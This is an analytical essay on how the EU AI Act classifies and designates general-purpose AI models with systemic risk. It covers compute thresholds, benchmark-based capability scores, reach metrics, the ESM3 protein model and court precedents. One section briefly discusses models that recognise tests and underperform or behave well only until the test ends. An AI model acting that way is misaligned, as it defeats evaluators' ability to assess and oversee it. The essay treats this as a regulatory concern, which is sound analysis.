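The AI Office must already have some kind of working list of providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests of 24 August included additional questions for these providers. The Office has not explained whether it identified them from notifications or from its own estimates. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September the Commission declined to comment even on which model versions were available in the EU.

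Confidentiality may explain part of the silence, because a notification reveals a developer's compute and sometimes its plans for an unreleased model. Some providers may also have decided that contesting the classification is not worth the effort. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, according to the Commission, and are already doing the work that a successful rebuttal would spare them. A smaller developer just above the threshold has more to gain from contesting, but no published decision shows how far behind the frontier its model would need to be for a challenge to succeed.

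## Classifying models by tested capabilities

A compute threshold can miss a capable model that its developer trained efficiently. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so it would need about 98 trillion tokens of training to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The longest training runs among the Commission's examples used 36 trillion tokens, so the model is probably below the threshold. Yet it scores 147 on a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, while Llama 3.1-405B, trained with almost four times the threshold compute, scores 129. Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act is meant for such cases and puts a model in the systemic-risk class if tests show high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute.

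### Whether the rule applies before the Commission acts

Point (b) of Article 51(1) requires a decision by the European Commission, but point (a) does not mention one. The Commission interprets this difference literally in its guidelines, so under point (a) a model is classified as having systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must comply from then on.

For now, the Commission does not expect providers to notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If a model below that threshold matches the market leader's capabilities, its provider therefore seems to be bound by the safety and security duties without having to notify the Commission.

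A narrower reading would avoid this odd result. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a model meets the condition if it has high-impact capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools ...". If the evaluation is part of the condition, no model can meet it until the Commission has chosen the tools. The guidelines don't adopt this reading, but enforcement will probably follow it. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching these duties only if the breach was intentional or negligent, and negligence is hard to prove when there was no official test. A provider would have less of an excuse if it had advertised its model as the best in the world.

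The Commission may not choose official tests for some time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and listed systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. Article 51 still contained no benchmark in July. According to the European Commission's online text of Recital 111, the tools chosen should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

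### Reducing many scores to one

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a possible test, developed for the Joint Research Centre, that combines several benchmarks into one measure of general capability and compares a model's score with that of a reference model. The paper leaves open whether the method would be suitable as a legal tool under Article 51.

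The regulator begins by choosing benchmarks. Each should measure general ability, be widely accepted and publicly available, and cost no more than about $1,000 and three days of one person's work to run. It must also still have room for improvement: Hobbhahn and colleagues treat a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They suggest six:

- **MMLU-Pro:** multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.
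- **GPQA-diamond:** science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- **MATH, level 5:** the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.
- **HumanEval:** short programming tasks.
- **SWE-Bench Verified:** a sample of 50 tasks that involve fixing real software.
- **MLE-Bench:** a reduced set of machine-learning engineering tasks.

At those limits, running all six would take at most 18 working days and cost at most $6,000, which is trivial compared with a training run that costs tens of millions.

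The next step is to collect scores for many models, including weak ones. For their demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used 33 models' scores on the first four benchmarks, and estimated a few missing scores.

Principal component analysis then turns this table into one number per model. On a chart with MMLU-Pro scores on one axis and MATH scores on the other, each model is a point. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the points form a sloping band. The analysis finds the line along which the points are most spread out, and a model's position on that line is its capability score. The calculation works the same way with four benchmarks. Before running it, the analyst rescales each benchmark's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, so that a test with widely scattered results doesn't dominate.

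In the demonstration, this single line accounted for 69% of the variation in the scores. An average model scores 0, and a model one standard deviation above average on all four benchmarks scores about 2. With test results written as fractions, the formula is:

Capability = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Finally, the regulator picks a reference model it considers to be on the border of the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, only as an illustration. They thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic choices for mid-2025.

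Here is the calculation for two of their models:

| Benchmark | Weight | Qwen2.5-72B: result | Qwen2.5-72B: points | Llama 3.1-405B: result | Llama 3.1-405B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.714 | 1.86 | 0.732 | 1.90 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.449 | 1.47 | 0.359 | 1.17 |
| MATH, level 5 | 2.30 | 0.603 | 1.39 | 0.452 | 1.04 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.823 | 1.63 | 0.829 | 1.64 |
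| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| **Capability** | | | **1.1** | | **0.5** |

Qwen2.5-72B is above the GPT-4o cut-off and Llama 3.1-405B is below it. The compute threshold reverses both classifications, because Alibaba trained the Qwen model with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and Meta used nearly five times as much for Llama.

Nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off. Only six would reach it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference model, and only two with o1-preview. A plain average of the four results selects the same nine models as the formula, so the choice of reference model matters far more than the statistical method. Choosing the reference model is a policy decision, which Hobbhahn and colleagues leave to the regulator.

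Leaving out any one benchmark reversed the order of only about 4% of the pairs of models. This suggests that the ranking as a whole is stable, but a legal test depends on the order near the cut-off, where models can be very close together. Mistral Large missed the cut-off by 0.05, and two more correct answers per hundred on GPQA-diamond would have put it in the class.

### What safety benchmarks can add

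A general score measures how able a model is, and says little directly about harm. In a companion study, Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposed a "dual trigger" that would also take account of tests for particular harms. He looked at what was available for the four systemic risks that the GPAI Code of Practice requires providers to assess:

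| Risk | State of testing in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Fairly mature | Meta's CyberSecEval, which includes tests of offensive skills |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Several efforts under way | RAND's work on benchmarks of biological knowledge |
| Harmful manipulation | Early | MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to send it money |
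| Loss of control | Early | METR's measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete alone |

Safety tests in general are plentiful, and one survey that Vanschoren cites lists 144. But many cover only one narrow behaviour, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Much of the earlier research was about offensive or biased content, whereas the code puts more weight on misuse and security. Vanschoren found no common standards for running the tests, so results from two providers may not be comparable.

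Many safety benchmarks are also unsuitable for classification because they measure a model's safeguards rather than its capabilities. AILuminate, for example, tests how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal content. A model that always refused would pass, even if it could give excellent help to someone who got around the refusals. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the systemic-risk class, so a classification test would have to measure what the model can do without them.

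Vanschoren would save money by testing in two stages. All GPAI models would undergo cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. They would go on to the expensive tests only if they scored well on general capability, raised concerns about manipulation or loss of control, or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. This is sensible for most risks, but it weakens his own argument that a model behind the frontier can be dangerous, because a mediocre model with unusual skill in biology might never reach the biological tests.

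### Where a cut-off would fall on a current scale

The four benchmarks in the 2025 demonstration are now too easy to separate the leading models. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining old and new benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

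Expected result = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α describes how steeply results rise on that benchmark. If C equals D, the expected result is 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty gets 73%, and one three units above gets 95%. Beyond that, better models all score almost the same. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 results, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

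The published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The number means nothing by itself, but differences between models do. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The highest-scoring model released by the end of July 2026 was Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. Counting the models in Epoch AI's table gives an idea of how many different cut-offs would have caught at that time:

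| Cut-off | Index score | Models at or above it | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the leader | 157.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Within 7 points, or half a year's progress | 155.5 | 14 | 3 |
| Within 14 points, or a year's progress | 148.5 | 44 | 10 |
| Fixed at the level of GPT-5 | 150.0 | 36 | 10 |

Erben and colleagues wanted a threshold to single out 10 to 20 models, and a margin of seven points would come closest to that number. It would cover only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot, leaving out all those from Google and xAI. A regulator might reasonably find that too narrow.

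A capability figure can quickly go out of date. Only GPT-5 itself would have reached the fixed cut-off in August 2025, but 36 models would have reached it less than a year later. A cut-off set at the level of GPT-4, which the EU's negotiators had in mind in 2023, would now include Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token.

A relative cut-off stays selective, but models drop out of the class quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, that model ranked second of 148 when Anthropic released it in November 2025 and 61st of 240 about a year later. By then the best score was 173. A seven-point margin would have put the cut-off at 166, above the score of Claude Fable 5, which had led a few months earlier.

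The index is also less precise than a legal threshold needs to be. With the cut-off at 155.5, six of the 14 models in the class have 90% uncertainty ranges that extend below it, and 11 models outside the class have ranges that extend above it. Scores can also change later, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 150 to 152 this way. A law could deal with this by fixing one version of the calculation for, say, six months and requiring closer examination of models near the cut-off.

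A law that relied on Epoch AI's index would also have to specify whose version counts. Anthropic has its own version, which uses mostly private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of benchmarks doesn't distort the ranking much. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with a capability measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. But both measures could have the same faults, for example if developers train their models to do well on benchmarks.

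### Benchmarks that wear out or leak

Even very hard benchmarks now stay useful for only a short time. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and Epoch AI now lists a best result of 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 launch announcement, reports 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule, a benchmark must be removed once the three leading models score this close to the maximum.

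They propose reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months. A combined scale makes that easier because a new test can be added before an old one stops being useful. But Ho and colleagues warn that the scale probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. The newest tests, which matter most for distinguishing the leading models, therefore have the least certain positions on the scale. Six-monthly updates would also be awkward if each needed a new delegated act, so the Commission would probably want an act that fixed the method and let the AI Office choose the tests.

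Public benchmarks can also leak into training data, and a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. Keeping the questions private would prevent leaks, but providers could not then test their own models. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest giving providers public tests and having the regulator check the results with hidden ones.

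If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model looks more capable than it is. For classification, this is less worrying than an error that makes a model look weaker, because the provider has a strong incentive to point it out.

### Results that depend on how the test is run

In the 2025 demonstration, DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models at the time, came third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and say that a real system would need much more rigour. They also propose an early exit, in which a model scoring less than 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50%, so it would have left the process after one faulty test, even though it is about ten points above GPT-4o, the reference model, on Epoch AI's scale.

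Safeguards cause a newer version of this problem. Claude Fable 5 refuses some prompts, and testers can either count a refusal as a failure or pass the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on about 8% of tasks. Some evaluators tried to measure Claude Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get. The Commission's position on safeguards suggests that measuring the model alone is the right approach for classification, but outside testers may be unable to turn the safeguards off.

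Tools and time also affect test results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A legal test would have to specify how long a model may work. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, advise evaluators to also consider the software around a model, because it affects what the model can do.

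Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every model the same instructions and, for agent tests, the same basic tools for running commands and editing code. They aim to compare models fairly, not to find the best result each could achieve. Identical conditions can still be unfair, because a token limit that suits one model can severely hamper another. Letting providers show that a different set-up gives a better result would be safer, but they have no reason to do so when a better result brings more duties.

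The AI Office can now run its own evaluations, but providers still make many of the important choices, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that providers don't have to disclose these choices as decisions, and proposes a public classification that would make them visible.

### Deliberately low scores

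A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties could train its model to do badly on the official tests, or could run the tests carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers use the same benchmarks to compare models. They would also ban training on the test questions and let the regulator's result replace the provider's if the regulator got a much better result with the same method.

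A model may also underperform without its developer intending it, if it has learned to behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers of leading models reported in 2026 that their models often recognised tests. This is probably a small problem for a general score, because a model would have to underperform consistently in mathematics, science and programming to lower its position without producing obvious outliers. It is a bigger problem for tests of harmful behaviour, where a model that recognises the test only has to behave well until it ends.

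### Results that arrive after training

A provider can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but it can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists. In the earlier example of a 72-day training run, the extra duties applied from day 36 under the compute threshold. If they depended on a capability test of the finished model, they would apply after day 72 at the earliest, so the duty to protect the model from theft would not apply during training.

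Providers could narrow the gap by forecasting or by testing unfinished versions, but at the recent pace the leading score rises about seven points during a six-month project.

One test at the end of training isn't enough either. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on Epoch AI's scale in December 2024. Less than a month later, DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by training V3 further, scored 140, a gain equal to nearly half a year of progress at the industry's recent pace. The preamble allows for this in Recital 111, which notes that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. A provider would therefore have to test again after every major update, and compute would still be the only practical basis for early notice.

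### One general score or a test for each danger

A combined score fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities well, because both compare a model with the most advanced ones. The score is less useful for identifying specific dangers. In the 2025 demonstration, it did not account for 31% of the variation between models, and a model's particular strengths or weaknesses would show up in that remainder. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the general index despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes a separate index for cybersecurity.

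A combined score would miss the invented model B from earlier, which is well behind the frontier but can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A test for that specific ability would catch it.

Article 51(1)(a) may not allow the second kind of test, because the European Commission equates having high-impact capabilities with being among the most advanced models and rejects a fixed level. One could still argue that B has a high-impact capability because it "matches" the most advanced models in biology. But on the Commission's view, it would be better to designate B under Annex XIII, which also mentions benchmarks.

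Tests for specific dangers are also harder to run. A public benchmark on making biological weapons could spread dangerous information. A good result on a biology quiz doesn't prove that a model can help an amateur in a laboratory. Checking that properly means comparing people who have the model with people who don't, which no regulator could do for every model on the market.

A workable arrangement would use both measures, with a different general cut-off for each purpose. A relative score could decide which models count as the most advanced. A much lower, fixed score, set at the level where the first worrying results appeared, could decide which models need a biological test. B would then have to take the test however far its competitors had moved ahead. The number of models above the fixed score would grow quickly, as the number above GPT-5's score did, so the first round of biological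 tests would have to be cheap and automated. Only the models that did well would go on to human trials.

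## Designating models below the compute figure

The European Commission can place a general-purpose AI model in the systemic-risk class by an individual decision, however little compute its training took. The Commission says in its FAQ that it has this power because some models "may present systemic risks despite not meeting the compute threshold". Model C is the obvious candidate among the four invented models, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute and 60 million monthly users in the EU.

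### From alert to decision

The Commission can start the designation process on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. The Commission had been able to designate models since August 2025, so for the first ten months it could act only on its own initiative.

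Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a GPAI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give a point of contact at the provider, the facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant. Article 52(4) mentions only the first kind of alert as a basis for designation, but this matters little because the Commission can act on its own initiative after reading either kind.

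The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. **Preparation.** Panel members can start work on an alert at any time. The Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would apparently do this work for free.
2. **Evidence.** The panel can't demand information from a provider itself. At least a third of the members must back a request, and the AI Office then decides whether it is necessary and proportionate.
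3. **Vote.** A simple majority must support the alert. The panel has 60 members, so that takes 31 votes.
4. **Response.** The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first.

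The two-week limit doesn't apply to the designation itself, for which the Act sets no deadline.

Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. If the Commission then confirms the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 requires each request to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has no new reasons to offer, and would have to challenge the decision in the EU courts, normally within two months.

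Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list should cover every such model, including those above 10^25 FLOP. Companies that build on a model would be able to check whether its provider has the extra duties.

### What the Commission can measure under Annex XIII

The Commission must take into account seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces in full. Some are simple counts, while others depend on standards that nobody has set.

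| Criterion | What the Commission can measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | An exact count from the provider | Says little about capability by itself |
| (b) Quality or size of the dataset | Size, in tokens | No agreed measure of quality |
| (c) Training compute, or training cost, time or energy | An estimate, usually from the provider | The model is already below the main compute figure |
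| (d) Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | A list of types | No official capability threshold for each type |
| (e) Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Test results | Results depend on how testers run the model, and its tools can change |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | Registered business users | Downloaded copies may have no registered users |
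| (g) Registered end-users | Accounts | People may use the model without an account or through another company's product |

The annex gives its seven criteria no weights and sets no minimum score. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", and the European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A provider could therefore know how its model fares on all seven criteria and still be unable to predict whether the model will be designated.

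Only criterion (f) sets a numerical threshold. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market if the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This is a low threshold, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses. The businesses don't have to use the model, so even a small model could meet the test once a large cloud company added it to its catalogue.

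The presumption settles only one criterion, which the Commission must still weigh against the others. If the presumption were enough on its own, many ordinary commercial models would be designated, including some with modest abilities and few actual users. The presumption could also miss a popular open-weight model, because its business users may never register with anyone.

### Measuring reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot and a developer who sends requests to the model from a program, but not someone who reads an article the model wrote. Counting such readers would make the measure useless, because almost every internet user would be within reach of the major models.

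Their study, written for the Joint Research Centre, proposes counting three groups each month:

- registered users who send the model more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- internet addresses that do the same where no registration is necessary
- customers who send more than a set number of requests through a programming interface

The minimum should be more than one request, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

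A model's developer often can't count all of the model's users alone, because other companies build products on it. Suppose a developer has 8 million users on its own app and 3,000 customers for its programming interface, one of which runs an app with 25 million users. The developer sees about 8 million users, but adding the two companies' reported figures gives about 33 million. If 2 million people use both apps, the true number is about 31 million. Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to have a negligible effect.

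They would therefore require reports from any company that gives enough people access to a GPAI model, whether or not it developed the model. They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. The regulator would add up the reported user numbers for each model and treat reach as relevant to systemic risk only if the total were much higher, perhaps in the millions. Nobody has good public data for setting either threshold, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before deciding.

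They reject two easier methods of counting users. Downloads, social media mentions and similar public signals don't show how many people use a model in a given month, or how many of them are in the EU. Surveys could estimate how many people use a chatbot, but most users don't know which model is answering them.

It is also unclear what counts as one model. Röttger and colleagues give a dated version of GPT-4o as their example, while the Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Under the Commission's approach, a model's user count would have to include the users of all those versions.

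#### Risks that grow with use

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with biases that have little effect on each user but add up across millions of people, and that can arise without an advanced model or a malicious user. For example, a chatbot might tend to argue against AI regulation, repeat gender stereotypes in stories, favour American cultural norms, or give misleading answers about climate change.

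Röttger and colleagues think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the risks it creates are probably less severe than those from the most capable models. But these risks are much more certain, and the researchers believe they are "almost certainly materialising right now".

The extra duties only partly fit these risks. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main risks in the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice all came from advanced capabilities. A provider could add tests for political or gender bias to its risk assessment, but protecting the model's parameters from theft would not reduce bias.

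#### Where the proposal stops

The study does not decide whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports. This is a serious gap because the proposal depends on companies that host other developers' models, and those companies are often not providers under the Act. The study also leaves out people who run a model privately and the use of models in critical places such as hospitals or power grids. A model with 5,000 users could matter a great deal if all of them controlled electricity networks.

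Röttger and colleagues say that reach "may have a legal basis" as a criterion. Their caution is appropriate because reach fits the Act's definition of systemic risk poorly. If the Commission designated model C solely for its number of users, the provider could use that definition to contest the decision. The designation would be easier to defend if it also rested on capability, with reach as supporting evidence.

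### A worked case: the protein model ESM3

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The company offers the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through its own interface, which filters requests for safety.

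Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the extra duties should apply to ESM3. They conclude that the law does not currently cover it in a meaningful way, and offer designation as one remedy.

#### The argument about risk

They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They draw on earlier work by Sandberg and Nelson, which showed that modest help with several steps can add up. In an invented example, an attacker with a 50% chance of completing each of seven independent steps has a 0.8% chance of completing them all. Raising the chance to 60% for four of the steps doubles the overall chance to 1.6%.

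Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and not supported by any experiment. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. Buying materials, working in a laboratory and avoiding detection remain difficult whatever software an attacker has. EvolutionaryScale says it removed the sequences of viruses and listed toxins from the open version's training data. That should make the open version less useful for designing a pathogen, though it does not prove the model is harmless.

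#### Whether ESM3 is a GPAI model

The Commission can designate only a GPAI model, so it must establish that a model is GPAI before applying the criteria in Annex XIII. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "significant generality", and that even the smallest version of ESM3 exceeds the preamble's mark of a billion parameters. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and describe what proteins do, which on a generous reading is a "wide range of distinct tasks". Other programs can also build on its results.

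Under the Commission's guidelines, ESM3 would probably not count as a general-purpose AI model. Qureshi and colleagues accept that it fails the indicative test, because it does not work with human language. The guidelines also list models of weather or "physical systems" as examples outside the definition. The Commission could still depart from its guidelines, but EU courts would expect it to give good reasons.

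The compute figure doesn't help as much as the paper suggests. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, ten times the indicative threshold for a GPAI model. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, however, the architecture method gives:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

EvolutionaryScale would have needed to train the small model on the whole dataset about 165 times to reach the paper's compute figure. The 98-billion-parameter version would have needed only a little over two passes, so the figure is almost certainly for that version. The small model's training compute was therefore probably below even 10^23 FLOP.

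This weakens the case for designation, because the paper's two main arguments apply to different models. An attacker could copy the open version and run it without a filter, but only the large version has enough compute to look like a GPAI model.

#### Whether its capabilities are equivalent

If ESM3 were a GPAI model, the next step would be easier. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output and refers to "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". This wording suggests the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models, instead of asking whether it matches a leading chatbot in general ability. Qureshi and colleagues cite evidence that ESM3 is at the frontier of protein design.

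A provider could object that the mention of biological sequences is meant for general models that can also handle them, or that no threshold for protein models exists. Both objections are reasonable, but they are weaker than the objection that ESM3 isn't a GPAI model.

#### What designation would achieve

Designating ESM3 would do little about copies of the open version that people already have. The usual safeguard would be to restrict access, which EvolutionaryScale already does for the larger versions. The company released ESM3 before August 2025, so it would have until August 2027 to comply. For the open version, it might claim the Act's exemption for models developed solely for scientific research, though its commercial licences would weaken that claim.

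Designating ESM3 would still show other developers of biological models that the rules could apply to them. The paper names AlphaFold, RFdiffusion and ProtGPT2 as models that may fall into the same gap. But if the Commission stretched "general" to cover ESM3, developers of many harmless scientific models might also have to meet the basic GPAI duties.

Qureshi and colleagues describe designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. They also suggest using other laws, such as export controls, or amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. An amendment would be slower, but it fits the problem best, because the concern about ESM3 is that it may be dangerous, which has little to do with how general it is.

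The scientific panel is well placed to examine the question. According to the European Commission, its members include Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the work on attack steps. But the panel can issue alerts only about GPAI models, so it would face the same obstacle.

### Designation in the EU's platform laws

The Commission has more experience designating online services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with harms such as illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the power of large "gatekeeper" companies.

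| | DSA | DMA | AI Act designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission designates | Online platforms and search engines | Companies, for particular services | Individual models |
| Main figures | 45 million monthly EU users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, plus turnover or market value | None that decides the case |
| Can it designate below the figures? | No | Yes, after a market investigation | Yes |
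| Time limit for doing so | Not applicable | Target of 12 months | None |
| When duties begin | Four months after notification of the decision | Within six months | When the provider learns of the decision |
| How designation can end | A full year below the figure | Review at least every three years, or sooner if facts change | Reassessment, on request after six months |

The DSA has the clearest rule, which selects platforms by reach. Hacker and colleagues explain that the largest platforms must deal with four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to minors and public well-being. Most of these risks grow with the number of users, so it makes sense to base the duties on reach.

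The AI Act also takes the figure of 10,000 business users from the DMA. The DMA counts only businesses that are active on a service, and it also requires a large number of end users and adds a financial test. The AI Act's presumption about reach uses the number without most of the conditions that made it selective. The requirement that a company's arguments "manifestly" call a presumption into question also comes from the DMA, and the Commission's guidelines apply it to models above 10^25 FLOP.

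#### What the courts have allowed

In the main cases so far, the EU's General Court has upheld designations that relied on figures in the law. Its rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged its designation under the DMA. It argued that its market value came mainly from its business in China. In July 2024 the court ruled that this value, together with TikTok's many EU users, showed that the company could make money from those users. The court approved the standard of proof the Commission had applied. It found some errors in the Commission's assessment but decided they did not affect the result.

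The online retailer Zalando had about 83 million monthly users in the EU, but it argued that only about 31 million should count under the DSA because the rest did not use the part of its site where other companies sell goods. In September 2025 the court let the Commission count everyone, since Zalando couldn't show which users had seen those companies' products. Amazon argued more broadly that online marketplaces don't pose systemic risks. The court rejected this argument in November 2025, holding that legislators had wide discretion to decide that very large ones could.

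In September 2025, the Commission lost a related case brought by Meta and TikTok over the fees they paid for supervision under the DSA, which depended partly on their user numbers. The court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have laid down its method for counting users in a delegated act. The Commission would be wise to put any general method for measuring a model's reach in a delegated act as well. Article 52(4) already lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII this way.

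These rulings give only limited support to a designation under the AI Act. ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon had to argue against a number in the legislation, whereas the Commission would have to justify an overall judgement about a model. Courts usually give the Commission some freedom in complex technical assessments, but they check its facts and reasoning.

Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, is a closer comparison. It fell short of the DMA's end-user threshold, but the Commission designated it in April 2024 after an investigation of nearly eight months. The Commission found that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, was close to the end-user threshold, and was hard for both groups to leave. Few AI models will have figures that support designation this clearly.

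### The price of flexibility

Individual designation lets the Commission respond to one unusual model without lowering the threshold for every other model. A threshold low enough to include C or the largest version of ESM3 would also cover a great many harmless models.

Designation is likely to be slow, however. Suppose the panel takes two months to prepare an alert and the AI Office uses its full two weeks. If an information request then takes two months, an evaluation four and the final decision one, the process lasts nine and a half months. At the recent pace, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index would rise by about 11 points in that time. By then, a designation based on the model's rank among its competitors would look dated. The delay would matter less for a model with a fixed dangerous ability, provided nobody had released its parameters in the meantime. The evaluators, of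 whom Stan counted 36 in July, would also have to set aside other work.

A company whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can't calculate whether the Commission will designate it, so the company may not know whether to budget for better security. But the duties that come with designation aren't retroactive, so the Commission can't fine the company for not meeting them before the decision. Clearer criteria would help with planning and legal challenges.

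Political pressure is harder to contain. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier critics who feared that vague criteria would lead to "uneven, politically influenced designations". Röttger and colleagues add that a focus on bias could make the rules more contentious in countries that see bias as a political matter. Pressure could also lead the Commission not to designate a model, which would be difficult to detect. The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations, but the publication requirement doesn't mention alerts, and the AI Office doesn't have to give reasons when it closes one. Publishing the alerts and the reasons for closing them, with trade secrets removed, would make it harder to suppress a warning.

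### No public designation by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a designation under Article 51(1)(b) or the list of models that Article 52(6) requires. It may have made decisions it has not announced.

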